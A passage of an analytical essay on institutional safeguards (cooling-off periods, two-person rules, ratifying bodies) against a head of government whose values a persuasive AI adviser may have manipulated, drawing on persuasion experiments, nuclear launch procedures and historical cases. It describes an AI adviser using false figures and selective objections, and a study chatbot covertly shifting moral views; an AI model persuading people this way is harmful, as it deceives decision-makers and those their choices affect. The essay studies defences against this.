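Judging roughly from these results, two weeks would be long enough for the head of government's anger to pass. But perhaps half of any manipulated shift in her policy opinions would remain, and possibly all of any manipulated shift in her moral views, so if the adviser had changed her values, she would probably sign the order again. Ten months would remove most of a shift in policy opinion produced by a single conversation, but most of the budget year would be over by then. A wait that long might do the same for a moral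 view, though there is not yet enough evidence to claim this.

### Contact with the adviser during the wait

The follow-up results come from people who had one conversation on an issue, or at most a few, and then stopped. But when a head of government spends every morning with her adviser, each new conversation can restore any effect that has faded since the last one.

A simple model shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that one conversation moves her view by 10 points and that 40 per cent of any shift survives a month. If she never talks to the adviser again, the shift is down to 4 points after one month and 1.6 after two. Now suppose that she has a similar conversation every month and that the effects add up. The shift then settles at a level *x* at which each new conversation exactly replaces what she lost over the month:

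*x* = 10 + 0.4*x*, so *x* ≈ 16.7.

After each conversation, her view would be about 17 points from where it started, and the gap would never shrink below about 7 points before the next. Under these assumptions a ten-month wait would achieve nothing, because she would end it further from her old view than she was after the first conversation. The effects may not add up in this way, but even if each conversation only returned the shift to 10 points, waiting would not undo it.

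The obvious remedy is for her to stop discussing the subject with that adviser until the wait is over. The wait could start on the day of their last conversation about it, and officials could check that date if the system keeps a log. This is far less drastic than the complete isolation that Wei Dai warned against, since she could still read, argue with her cabinet and talk to doctors and economists.

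A ban on the leader consulting the chatbot that advised her would be hard to enforce during the cooling-off period. She may have the same chatbot on her own phone, and her aides may use it too and repeat its arguments to her in good faith. She may also keep herself persuaded by defending the policy in speeches. And if the chatbot had taught her something, the ban would prevent her from asking it the follow-up questions an honest learner would ask.

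### Time for critics to reach the leader

The delay experiments provide very little evidence about how much other people could help. Only one of the responders who changed their answer in the 24-hour experiment had talked to anyone about it, and that person said the conversation had made no difference. A cooling-off period in government would normally involve much more argument, and the historical examples suggest that the argument matters.

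The best-known case is from 427 BC, after the city of Mytilene, on Lesbos, had revolted against Athens and lost. According to the historian Thucydides, the Athenian assembly voted in anger to kill all the city's adult men and enslave the women and children, and sent a ship with the order. By the next day many Athenians thought the decision cruel. Envoys from Mytilene and their supporters in Athens persuaded the authorities to reopen the question.

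The politician Cleon opposed any change, arguing that delay only helped the guilty by blunting the anger of the people they had wronged. A speaker called Diodotus replied that haste and anger are the greatest obstacles to good judgement. Without appealing to pity, he argued that if Athens killed even those who surrendered, future rebels would fight to the end. The assembly narrowly voted to reverse its decision and sent a second ship, whose crew rowed without stopping and arrived just as the Athenian commander was about to carry out the first order. Athens still executed the men it held most responsible for the revolt, more than a thousand of them by Thucydides' count.

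Before the Athenian assembly reversed its order against Mytilene, its anger had faded overnight and it had heard a new argument. We cannot know whether either alone would have been enough. Athens had no rule requiring a wait. The people of Mytilene were saved because the first order took time to cross the Aegean, whereas an email would have arrived before the assembly could reconsider.

*Federalist* No. 63, a 1788 essay usually credited to James Madison, defends the Senate in the proposed American Constitution partly as a source of delay. It argues that passion, or the "artful misrepresentations of interested men", will sometimes lead the public to demand something it will soon regret, and that a senate could hold the decision back until people had recovered their judgement. The essay adds that such a body would have spared the Athenians much anguish. The head of government in the second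 history is misled in much the same way. But the essay assumes that people who have been misled will come to see it, which is more likely if someone is free to point out the falsehoods than if time merely passes.

The British House of Lords has a modern version of this power. The Parliament Act 1911 took away its ability to block most bills for good and left it with a delay of about two years, which the Parliament Act 1949 cut to about one. To override the Lords, the elected House of Commons has to pass the same bill again in the next session. This resembles the requirement that a leader sign her order twice, except that here another body decides whether the wait applies. (Some countries go further for changes to the constitution and require two votes with an election in between.)

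A year's delay doesn't usually defeat a determined government. In 1990, the Lords rejected a bill that would let British courts try people for war crimes committed in Nazi Germany and the territory it occupied. The Commons passed it again, the Lords rejected it again, and it became law in 1991 without their consent. The delay gives opponents time to organise and the government a reason to compromise, but the bill can still become law if the Commons wants it at the end of the year. The head of government's budget order would get much less scrutiny, because the Lords can delay for only one month a bill that deals only with tax or public spending.

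How long critics need depends on what they have to do. A government statistician might expose the adviser's false figures in a few days. Hospitals might need several weeks to work out which wards they would have to close. A fair hearing for the claim that future people count as much as living ones could take months, and philosophers have not settled it in decades. Unlike the mere passage of time, criticism should do more damage to a view that rests on false figures than to one that rests on true ones. Time for criticism therefore makes the wait more likely to stop decisions that result from manipulation more often than those that result from learning, which such a safeguard must do if manipulation is rare.

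But critics can help only if they know about the order, and publicity makes it harder for the leader to back down. Oechssler and colleagues told responders that the proposer would learn only their final decision, so nobody would be seen changing their mind. They still suspected that some people stuck to their first answer because reversing it was uncomfortable. A head of government who has announced her new priorities on television would find it much harder to reverse them. One compromise is to show the order in confidence to the cabinet, the finance ministry and a few outside experts during the wait, and to publish it only after she has signed it a second time. But outsiders such as hospital patients could not object until it was too late.

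### Surviving the wait is not proof of learning

If the head of government still wants to move the money after ten months, her colleagues can't safely conclude that she learned something, nor can they safely conclude that the adviser manipulated her if she has lost interest.

The moral judgement experiments show that a view can last without being learned. In the Hong Kong study, the chatbot argued for strictness or leniency depending only on which side of the midpoint a participant's first rating fell. The participants did not know that it was trying to change their views, and many would surely object if they found out, yet the changes lasted for as long as the researchers followed them. The new views also lasted in the study with the two moral theories, but that study is harder to classify because its participants heard arguments for views that serious philosophers hold, and some of them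 may have learned something.

Sound views can also fade as people forget good arguments or what moved them on a hospital visit. The AI systems in the political experiments had instructions to persuade by providing information, much of which was accurate. So some of the participants whose opinions drifted back over ten months may have been losing a better-informed view and returning to an old prejudice. A leader might also drift back only because of constant pressure from colleagues who preferred the old budget.

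A wait by itself can reveal how the leader's values changed only if manipulated views fade faster than learned ones, and none of these experiments compared the two. If both fade at the same rate, fading will stop the same share of manipulated and learned decisions, and only critics can improve the odds that a remaining decision came from learning. Ratifiers who later review an order should therefore give little weight to the leader's continued support for it. They would learn more from whether she can answer the objections she heard during the wait.

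### What the wait costs a leader who is right

A cooling-off period only delays a leader who has learned something and doesn't forget it. That delay is a much smaller loss than a permanent refusal by another body. The loss is even smaller in consumer law. Sovern told Marketplace that a cooling-off period costs the company only some paper if the customer doesn't cancel.

A delay can do far more damage in government, because whatever harm the leader wants to end continues in the meantime. In the budget example, most of the benefits lie decades away, so a two-week delay would hardly affect them. But suppose a different leader comes to believe that long solitary confinement is torture, and orders an end to it for 5,000 prisoners. If she is right, a two-week wait means 10,000 more prisoner-weeks of torture, and a ten-month wait means about 215,000. The prisoners would endure this without any say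 in how long the wait should be.

When a change is easy to reverse, acting provisionally can reduce the harm caused by waiting. The prison leader could move the prisoners to ordinary cells at once and have them moved back if she did not confirm the order after the wait. If her new view turned out to result from manipulation, the prison service would have lost some money and perhaps some safety, but it could restore the old arrangement. The head of government could not do this with all of her order, because a hospital that has dismissed its surgeons can't easily get them back.

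A rule could require a wait before irreversible acts but let the leader stop or suspend them immediately. The Athenian assembly voted to kill the men of Mytilene, then changed its mind the next day and sent a second ship to cancel the order. If Athens had made every sudden reversal wait two weeks, that ship would have arrived long after the killing was over.

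## Two-person rules

Under a two-person rule, the finance ministry can't move the money until someone other than the head of government has also signed her order. A cooling-off period, by contrast, lets her confirm the order herself once the wait is over. Companies and public offices use two-person rules to guard against fraud and corruption, often calling them the four-eyes principle.

### What the second person does

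The rule should name the second person in advance, by office, so that the head of government can't pick a colleague who agrees with her. It might name the finance minister, with a deputy for when he is away. The head of government would sign the order and send it to him with the supporting figures and any written objections from her officials. He would then sign or refuse. If he signed the same day, the order would take effect that day, so approval under this rule can be much faster than a mandatory wait of weeks or months.

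The finance minister's signature could certify that the order came from the leader, that it is lawful, or that it is a good decision. Checking where the order came from protects against forgery, but she gave the order in both histories, so an official who checks only this will approve it in both. A legal check adds little, because a government can usually cut a hospital budget lawfully for a bad reason. To stop bad decisions more often than good ones, the finance minister has to judge whether the decision is good.

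The people who sign don't always know which of these they are certifying. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, a study of 16 English hospital trusts, describes one trust where the second signature on an infusion was meant to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings. Nurses there thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe. A finance minister might likewise sign because the sums add up, while everyone else assumes he has endorsed the policy.

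If the approver refuses, the leader's order fails and the old budget stands. The rule should treat silence past a deadline as refusal, and should stop the leader from taking the same order to the approver's deputy. It could also let her revise the order or appeal to the cabinet.

### The arithmetic of a second opinion

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models how an organisation's structure affects its mistakes. In the model, each reviewer sometimes accepts a bad project or rejects a good one. A project needs every reviewer's approval in what the paper calls a hierarchy, but only one reviewer's approval in a polyarchy.

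Suppose two reviewers each pass 30 per cent of bad proposals and 80 per cent of good ones, and make their mistakes independently. If both must agree, a bad proposal has a 9 per cent chance of passing (0.3 × 0.3) and a good one has a 64 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8).

| | Bad proposals that pass | Good proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 80% |
| Two reviewers, both must agree | 9% | 64% |
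| Two reviewers, either can approve | 51% | 96% |

This calculation overstates how much a two-person rule protects against bad orders, because it assumes that both people screen the proposal. A leader whose values have shifted has already been won over, and she says yes whether the argument was good or bad. Only the finance minister is screening, so 30 per cent of bad orders and 80 per cent of good ones pass. The rule therefore also blocks fewer good decisions than the calculation suggests.

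With these invented figures, he stops 70 per cent of bad orders and 20 per cent of good ones. If every manipulated order were bad and every learned one good, he would be 3.5 times as likely to stop a manipulated order as a learned one. If one shift in ten were due to manipulation, the rule would do more good than harm as long as stopping a manipulated order prevented more than about 2.6 times as much harm as stopping a learned one caused.

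Either kind of leader can be right or wrong, so suppose instead that only 80 per cent of orders from manipulated leaders are bad and only 80 per cent of orders from leaders who have learned something are good. The approver would then stop 60 per cent of the first group's orders and 30 per cent of the second's, and the required ratio of harms would rise to 4.5.

His own independence matters too. If he signs half of all orders out of deference and judges the rest as before, 65 per cent of bad orders and 90 per cent of good ones pass, so he stops half as many of each. The result is worse if he is also misled by the argument that misled her. If he then passes 60 per cent of bad orders and still only 80 per cent of good ones, the rule protects less but blocks as many good orders as it did when he judged every order independently.

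### Who checks the president

In 1973, Harold Hering, a decorated Vietnam War rescue pilot, was training to launch American nuclear missiles. Missile crews work under a two-person rule, so no officer can launch alone. According to the London Review of Books' *The President and the Bomb* (2017), Hering accepted that there were enough safeguards against a rash crew member, but asked who was checking the president. The air force removed him from training six days before graduation and eventually forced him to retire.

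The president still decides alone whether to order a nuclear strike. Advisers would brief him on its chances of success and its diplomatic and legal implications, according to a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). But Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, explained in the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that the president can consult all of them or none, and needs nobody's consent.

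Accounts differ on whether anyone else must confirm the president's launch order. Reader Supported News' *The President's Weapon* reports that another official, probably the secretary of defense, has to affirm that the person using the codes is the president. Blair denied that the secretary confirms the order in any way. In both accounts, the president doesn't need anyone to agree that the order is wise. Blair also told Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that launch crews have no real freedom to question the order.

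Officers must disobey a plainly illegal order, but it is unclear what would happen after they refused. At a Senate hearing in November 2017, a senator asked General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, about a president who ignored legal advice against a strike. Kehler said he would tell the president that he had a question and wasn't ready to proceed. When asked what would happen next, he said he didn't know.

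Near the end of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger improvised a second check by asking officers to consult him before acting, because Nixon had become so erratic, according to Axios' *The danger of "sole authority" on nuclear weapons* (2021). Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, adds that the instruction covered unexpected nuclear orders and that officers could contact Secretary of State Henry Kissinger instead. The instruction may have made a rash launch less likely, but Schlesinger's legal authority to give it was doubtful. Blair, who had not known about it, later asked who had really been in charge.

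### A proposal to add two signatures

Richard Betts, a political scientist, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor, propose a formal rule in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017). The secretary of defense would certify that a launch order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. The rule would apply only when the president wanted to use nuclear weapons first, so he could still retaliate on his own authority.

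Neither official has to certify that the strike is wise. But in a longer article, *The President and the Bomb*, Betts and Waxman (2018) argue that the requirement would bring both officials into the decision and give the cabinet time to remove an irrational president under the Twenty-fifth Amendment. The legal check would also cover more than it does in the budget example, because the law of armed conflict requires any use of force to be necessary and proportionate. An attorney general who applied those tests seriously would have to consider much of the case for the strike.

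Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, objects that the delay from requiring more approvals would weaken deterrence. Adversaries have to believe that the weapons will always work when the president needs them, and that nobody can use them without authority. If they doubt that a launch would come in time, they may try to take advantage. Whitlark accepts that approval from two officials would be quicker than approval from Congress, but thinks even that delay may be unwise. She would prefer defence and legal officials to work through possible scenarios with Congress in peacetime.

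Betts and Waxman reply that the rule exempts retaliation and American forces can survive a first strike and hit back, so an enemy would gain little from a slower decision on first use. They concede that the rule could cause a problem if the president wanted to strike first against an enemy about to attack. They accept this risk because leaders in a crisis may be unable to tell whether an enemy is preparing to attack or to defend itself. Betts and Waxman also think an unnecessary nuclear war would be worse than a missed chance to pre-empt one.

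The exemption answers the objection about retaliation well, but it also creates a weakness. Betts and Waxman list false warnings from faulty sensors among the dangers that extra signatures would reduce. A president who believed such a warning would think an attack was under way and that the exemption applied. The exemption would also give anyone who wanted to manipulate a president into a launch a reason to invent an attack.

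The president could also waive the rule if it rested only on an executive order. Betts and Waxman expect that this would be hard to do quickly without alarming officials once two departments had built the rule into their procedures. A law would be harder to undo, but a president might call it unconstitutional and refuse to follow it. Congress had not passed one by early 2022, according to Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022).

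Requiring a second signature is easier to justify for nuclear first use than for the health budget. A wrongful launch could kill millions of people, so the rule could be worth having even if it rarely stopped one and caused many missed opportunities. With the budget order, a wrongful refusal might do about as much harm as a wrongful approval. If so, the rule is worth having only if the finance minister is good at telling good orders from bad ones.

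### When the person with the veto gives in

A veto helps only if its holder is willing to use it. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with 192 participants at the University of Munich. In each of ten rounds, one player, the briber, could send money to another, the official. The official could accept it and then do the briber a favour, which earned the briber money but took a larger sum from other participants or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

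In some versions, one official decided alone. In others, two officials first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages. If they did not reach agreement, the honest choice took effect, so either official could veto the corrupt deal.

Corruption was more common with two officials than with one, although the veto should have reduced it if they had decided independently. With one official, 25 per cent of possible deals ended in corruption. With two, the figure was 47 per cent when each official received the full bribe and 42 per cent when they split it. When the two officials at first disagreed about doing the favour, 73 per cent of cases still ended in a corrupt deal if each received the full bribe, and 53 per cent if they split it. The official who was against it usually gave way, although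 he could have blocked the deal by holding out.

The messages suggest why. Schikora sorted them into 132 statements, of which 56 per cent were about how to earn more from the briber and only 12 per cent mentioned the harm to others. But both officials made money from a lasting corrupt relationship, so the reluctant one had a reason to agree. A finance minister doesn't usually profit from moving a hospital budget, though he may depend on the head of government for his job, and she will argue with him for much longer than a minute. The comparison also uses only 28 pairs of officials.

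Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) found no such increase in *Do two bribe less than one?*, an experiment that put the second person on the briber's side. Adding that person made no difference when people played once and reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. The effect of a second person therefore seems to depend on who the two people are and what they stand to gain.

### Double-checks in hospitals

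Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Both nurses want to get the dose right, so these checks are a better test of whether a second person catches honest mistakes than cases where the two people could share a bribe.

Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses at least partly double-checked nearly all of those, but only 36 of the checks, or 1 per cent, were independent. Another 92.5 per cent were "primed", meaning that the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose she had worked out.

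Errors were not significantly less common when nurses carried out a required double-check. The estimated odds of an error were 11 per cent lower, with a plausible range from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. When nurses chose to do an optional double-check, the odds were 29 per cent lower. People may check more carefully when they have decided a check is needed, but nurses may also have chosen to double-check when they had more time, which could itself reduce errors. The two estimates are also close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

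Thirty-six independent checks are too few to show whether such checks fail. But these results do show that a two-signature rule can produce both signatures almost every time without a second judgement. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff carried out a median of only one of the seven steps in a proper double-check.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, gives several reasons why double-checking can fail. Nurses are busy, they come to treat the check as routine, and each may rely on the other to catch mistakes. Junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. One nurse interviewed for *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care* thought the checker should be the more experienced of the two. A government can't follow that advice literally, since nobody in it outranks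 its head, but it can choose a checker who knows the subject better than the leader does and doesn't need her favour.

### Making the second judgement independent

When the head of government brings her order to the finance minister, she will naturally explain why she changed her mind. That primes him. If her adviser gave her only the weak objections and several false figures, he will now hear the same selection from someone he trusts. He may also consult the same AI system himself, in which case his agreement adds very little. (Several AI systems can share mistakes too.)

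Under a better procedure, the approver would receive the leader's order and the public data before the two speak. His own staff would check the figures without help from her adviser, and he would write down a provisional verdict with reasons. She would make her case to him only after that. If he changed his verdict, he would have to say which argument or fact had changed it. This takes little effort and leaves a record that others can examine later.

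The leader and the reviewer still have to talk, even though the bribery experiment suggests that the person with the veto gives way during that conversation. If the leader has learned something, the reviewer may need to hear her reasons before he can see it. A reviewer who never heard the argument for future generations would judge the new budget by the values that led to the old one. The written verdict lets him listen to her without losing track of what he thought beforehand.

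Zhao and colleagues recommend that hospitals reserve independent double-checks for higher-risk situations and provide the staff and time to do them properly. Westbrook and colleagues found that even the usual checks, most of which were not independent, took 6.4 minutes each. A finance minister who had to review every large transfer independently would soon start to skim, so a two-person rule should apply only to a short list of decisions.

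### A colleague who shares the old values

The finance minister may refuse the order simply because he still believes what the head of government used to believe. This is quite likely, since she may well have appointed him when she believed it too. He might be honest, careful and free of outside influence, and still stop her from correcting a mistake they had both made for years.

Suppose that a reviewer stops 90 per cent of bad orders and 80 per cent of good ones. He would look like an excellent safeguard to anyone who counted only the bad orders he stopped. If manipulated orders are always bad, learned orders are always good and manipulation causes one shift in ten, then for the review to do more good than harm, stopping a manipulated order must avert more than eight times as much harm as stopping a learned one causes. The figure was about 2.6 for the more open-minded reviewer.

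A veto held by one person also gives opponents of a change an easy target. Anyone who profits from the old budget needs to win over only the finance minister, and could use a persuasive AI to do it. The rule protects against manipulation of the leader, but it also lets someone who manipulates the minister block a change based on what the leader has learned.

Requiring the second person to give written reasons for a refusal would help somewhat. The leader can answer or accept an objection such as "the figures on page 3 are wrong", but "we have always put patients first" shows only that her colleague has not changed his mind. A right of appeal would help more, because one colleague's old values would no longer settle the matter. A refusal would then delay her decision and require her to make a better argument.

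### Choosing and dismissing the second person

The head of government could avoid all of these drawbacks by appointing a finance minister who already agrees with her, or by dismissing one who refuses. But she would also lose the protection, because the second signature on the order would show only that she had found someone willing to sign.

In October 1973, Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left office. Robert Bork, the next in line, carried out the order. The Betts and Waxman plan has the same weakness, because a president can dismiss both the secretary of defense and the attorney general, and the plan provides for alternates when they are unavailable.

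A leader's power to appoint the second person matters even if the leader never dismisses anyone. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) finds that the quality of managers varies more over time when the authority to appoint them is more centralised, partly because a highly capable decision-maker then has a large influence on who gets appointed. If this applies to governments, the quality of the second person would tend to depend on the leader's judgement, so the check would tend to be weakest when that judgement was poor and the check mattered most.

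A simple way to keep a leader from avoiding a refusal by replacing the official is to leave the decision to whoever held the office when she issued the order. She could still dismiss her finance minister, but he would first rule on the order she had already sent him. A fixed term would protect him for longer, and another body could appoint him. Each of these protections also makes a mistaken veto harder to overcome, so the more secure his position, the more important it is that she can appeal.

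## Approval by a wider body

A finance minister acting alone may refuse the budget order out of stubbornness, or sign it because he is afraid for his job. If a cabinet, legislature or board has to approve it instead, one member's stubbornness or fear can't decide the outcome. Anyone who wants a bad order approved also has to persuade more people. But a group takes longer to decide, and its members may all make the same mistake.

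### Setting up the body

Whoever writes the rule has to decide who votes. The cabinet can meet within a day and knows the budget, but the head of government usually appoints its members and can dismiss them. A parliamentary committee depends on her less, though some of its members will oppose whatever she proposes. A panel of outside experts may be independent of both, but voters can't remove it. Hospital patients and staff could sit on any of these bodies or lobby their members, but people born eighty years from now can't. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales speaks for them and can advise public bodies and review their work, but can't block a decision.

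Who appoints the members of a group matters, as it does with a single checker. If five members serve five-year terms and one seat opens each year, a new leader needs at least two years to choose a majority. She could still influence members by hinting that she would give them other posts after their terms. A secret ballot would protect members who fear her, but it would also prevent the public from learning who had approved a disastrous order.

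The voting threshold can be a simple majority or higher, and it can be a share of everyone entitled to vote or only of those present. If it is a share of everyone entitled to vote, an absence has the same effect as a no vote, so opponents can defeat an order by staying away.

A wider body's refusal can either block a decision or only delay it. If the body can only delay, as with the House of Lords, a leader who keeps her support elsewhere eventually gets her way. That is reasonable for a decision that her successor could reverse, but not for an irreversible one, because later leaders can't correct it once it goes ahead.

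Finally, the rule needs to cover deadlock, since members may tie or too many seats may be empty for the body to meet. The US Federal Election Commission needs four of its six members for a quorum, and vacancies left it unable to decide cases for much of the time between September 2019 and December 2020. If an order took effect whenever the ratifiers failed to vote in time, the head of government would gain by leaving seats empty, but if it lapsed, her opponents would gain by stalling. A compromise is to let the order lapse but allow her to take it to the full legislature after a fixed number of weeks.

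### What several votes add

The jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785, assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right and votes independently. If that chance is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and adding voters brings its chance of being right closer to certainty.

Suppose that each of five members passes good value shifts 80 per cent of the time and bad ones 30 per cent of the time, like the single reviewer in the earlier example. If each member approves with probability *q*, the chance that exactly *k* out of *n* approve is

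C(*n*, *k*) × *q*ᵏ × (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. For a bad shift, this gives a 13.2 per cent chance of exactly three votes in favour, 2.8 per cent of four and 0.2 per cent of five. A simple majority therefore passes it about 16 per cent of the time.

| | Good shifts that pass | Bad shifts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One member decides | 80% | 30% |
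| Three of five must agree | 94% | 16% |
| Four of five must agree | 74% | 3% |
| All five must agree | 33% | 0.2% |

A majority vote of five members stops more bad shifts and fewer good ones than a single member does. Requiring a fourth vote stops another 13 of every 100 bad shifts, but also another 20 of every 100 good ones. If one shift in ten is bad, the fourth vote is worth requiring only when stopping a bad shift prevents more than about 14 times as much harm as stopping a good one causes. A first nuclear strike might meet that test, but moving a third of a health budget probably would not.

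These figures assume that the members judge independently. Suppose that half the time they all follow the chair, who is no better a judge than they are. The majority then approves 87 per cent of good shifts and 23 per cent of bad ones, so the body loses half its advantage over a single reviewer. Members could write down a provisional verdict before they meet, as the finance minister did. They should still meet, because one of them may have found a false figure that the others missed. The theorem leaves out discussion, which can make each member a better judge but a less independent one.

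### When the leader is ahead of the ratifiers

Condorcet's result also implies that if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote is less likely to be right than a single member, and adding members makes it even less likely.

This could easily happen with a moral view that is sound but ahead of its time. Suppose each member would pass such a view only 40 per cent of the time, because it contradicts what nearly everyone of their generation learned as children. A body of five would pass it 32 per cent of the time by majority vote, or 9 per cent if four members must agree. Under majority vote, the figure falls to 25 per cent with eleven members and about 2 per cent with 101.

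In April 1791, William Wilberforce asked the House of Commons for permission to introduce a bill abolishing the British slave trade. The prime minister, William Pitt, spoke in favour. The Commons refused by 163 votes to 88, so about 35 per cent of those voting supported a view that hardly anyone now disputes. Parliament did not abolish the trade until 1807.

The reversal changes how useful the safeguard is. Suppose again that one shift in ten is bad. When members pass 80 per cent of good shifts, a simple-majority vote does more good than harm even if stopping a bad shift prevents only two-thirds as much harm as stopping a good one causes. When they pass 40 per cent, stopping a bad shift has to prevent more than seven times as much harm as stopping a good one causes. Nobody can tell from a body's record which situation it is in, because that would require knowing which of its past refusals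 were mistakes.

Letting the leader try again helps a sound view pass when opinion is moving in its favour. If each member's chance of approving it rises from 40 to 60 per cent over a decade, the chance that a majority approves rises from 32 to 68 per cent. But repeated attempts also help bad proposals. If a bad proposal has a 16 per cent chance of passing each time it goes to a newly chosen set of members, it has about an even chance of passing at least once in four attempts. A limit of, say, one attempt a year would at least prevent a leader from wearing members down with repeated requests.

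### A referendum on ending white rule

In February 1990, South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, lifted the ban on the African National Congress and announced that he would release Nelson Mandela. De Klerk had spent his career in the National Party, which had built apartheid, and colleagues knew him as a conservative. Historians disagree about how much he acted from conscience and how much in response to sanctions, unrest and the end of the Cold War.

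White opponents said De Klerk had no mandate to negotiate away white rule. In February 1992, his party lost a by-election in Potchefstroom to the Conservative Party, which wanted to keep apartheid. De Klerk called a referendum of white voters and said he would resign if he lost. On 17 March, about 69 per cent of those voting backed him, on a turnout of about 85 per cent.

After the 1992 referendum, opponents of de Klerk's change of course could no longer plausibly claim that most white South Africans were against negotiation. The talks broke down several times but led to the country's first election open to all races, in April 1994. White voters approved the negotiations even though they had a great deal to lose, so people asked to approve a change don't always vote to protect their own privileges. They also knew that refusal was likely to hurt them, because sanctions had begun to lift and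 could return.

The referendum was a favourable test for de Klerk, however. He chose the date and the question, which asked voters whether they supported continuing a reform process aimed at a new constitution through negotiation. It didn't ask them to accept majority rule. By then he had also been acting on his new policy for two years, and could hardly have put Mandela back in prison. A manipulated leader with the same control over the question and the date might also win. A rule that relies on a referendum should therefore let someone other than the leader write the question.

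The black majority had no vote. They would probably have approved an end to white rule by a far larger margin, but de Klerk needed the approval of the voters who could have stopped him.

### Magistrates who defended their privileges

Fifteen years before the slave trade vote, the people asked to ratify a reform in France responded very differently from de Klerk's white voters. Early in 1776, Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, finance minister to the young Louis XVI and a friend of Condorcet, presented six edicts. The most important ones would end the *corvée*, which forced peasants to work unpaid on the royal roads, and abolish most of the guilds that controlled who could practise a trade. A tax on landowners, including nobles, would pay for the roads instead.

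Royal edicts normally took effect in the Paris region only after the Parlement of Paris registered them. The Parlement was a law court, and most of its magistrates were nobles who owned their posts. It accepted one minor edict and protested against the others. The magistrates argued that making nobles pay for the roads would erase the distinctions between clergy, nobles and commoners that they thought the kingdom depended on.

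Formally, the Parlement could only delay the edicts. The king could override it by attending in person, and he did so on 12 March. But Turgot had made other enemies at court and within the government, and Louis dismissed him in May. By the end of August, the crown had restored the *corvée* and, in an altered form, the guilds. The Parlement's resistance was one of several causes of this reversal, but it gave opponents of the edicts time to organise.

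Turgot had held his views for years, so the change was in the crown's policy, not in his values. The ratifiers were judging a tax that they would have had to pay, while the peasants who did the unpaid work had no seat among them. This conflict of interest would have been just as great if the king had undergone a moral conversion.

Requiring written reasons would not have exposed this conflict, because the magistrates gave reasons at length and may have believed them. Their defenders could point out that the Parlement was one of the few checks on an absolute king. A rule could exclude members who would personally lose a lot from an order, but for a broad tax that might exclude nearly everyone. Reserving some seats for people on the other side of the question is more practical. In the budget example, hospital managers shouldn't hold a majority.

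### Presidents who switched after the election

Voters can also ratify a leader's change of course after it happens. The political scientist Susan Stokes studied this in *Mandates and Democracy* (2001), which covers Latin American presidential elections from 1982 to 1995. In roughly a quarter of them, the winner campaigned for job protection and gradual change, then adopted the free-market policies he had warned against.

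Alberto Fujimori won Peru's 1990 election against the novelist Mario Vargas Llosa, who had openly proposed harsh measures to end hyperinflation. Within two weeks of taking office, Fujimori introduced similar measures. In April 1992, he closed Congress with the army's support. In 1995, after inflation had fallen and the economy had grown, voters re-elected him with about 64 per cent of the vote.

Stokes considers two explanations for these switches. A president may give in to lenders or businesses against voters' interests, or he may believe that voters are mistaken about what will work and expect them to approve once they see the results. She concludes that some presidents did switch because they thought the unpopular policy was better for their constituents. She also concludes that abrupt switches damage democracy, because voters can't choose between programmes that candidates don't intend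 to follow.

Most of these presidents changed their views about how to make an economy grow, or admitted views they had hidden, rather than changing what they valued. Their cases are still relevant to this safeguard because voters at the next election could judge a policy by its effects, without needing to know why the president had switched. Cabinet ministers asked to approve the policy in advance could not have seen those effects. But a leader may lose an election because commodity prices fall, or win because they rise, and Fujimori's case shows that a leader may remove a body that stands in his way before the election.

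Voters can't judge the head of government's order by its results at the next election. By then, hospitals would have closed wards and voters would have seen nearly all of the harm, but most of the benefits would still be decades away. This would be equally true if her values had changed because she had learned something.

### An election between proposal and decision

Some constitutions require an election before an amendment can receive final approval. Under Sweden's 1974 constitution, parliament must pass an amendment twice in identical form, by a simple majority each time, with a general election between the two votes. Parliament must normally receive the proposal at least nine months before the election, so that voters have time to learn about it.

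In Norway, a member of parliament has to propose a constitutional amendment during one parliamentary term, but parliament doesn't vote on it until after the next election. Passing it requires a two-thirds majority. The new parliament can accept or reject the text but can't rewrite it.

In the jury example, two votes work better than a higher threshold. If two separate groups of five each decide by simple majority, a bad shift has about a 3 per cent chance of passing both votes and a good one has about an 89 per cent chance. Requiring four votes out of one group of five blocks about as many bad shifts but passes only 74 per cent of good ones. In a real parliament, the advantage of two votes would be smaller, because many members keep their seats and vote with the same party both times.

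The election between the two votes also makes temporary persuasion less useful. The effect of a single AI conversation on policy opinions had mostly faded after five to ten months, and an amendment can take several years. A manipulator seeking an amendment in Sweden would have to keep one parliament persuaded and then hope that voters didn't replace it.

Under such a procedure, a leader can still act on concern for future people. In 1992, Norway added an article to its constitution giving people a right to a healthy environment and requiring the state to safeguard that right for future generations. If the head of government wanted to write a similar duty into her country's constitution, a delay of a few years might do little harm. The same delay would make no sense for this year's hospital budget, which would expire before the second vote. Voters also weigh many issues at once in an election,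 so a party can win because of its tax policy and then claim approval for an amendment that few voters had heard of.

### OpenAI and the state attorneys general

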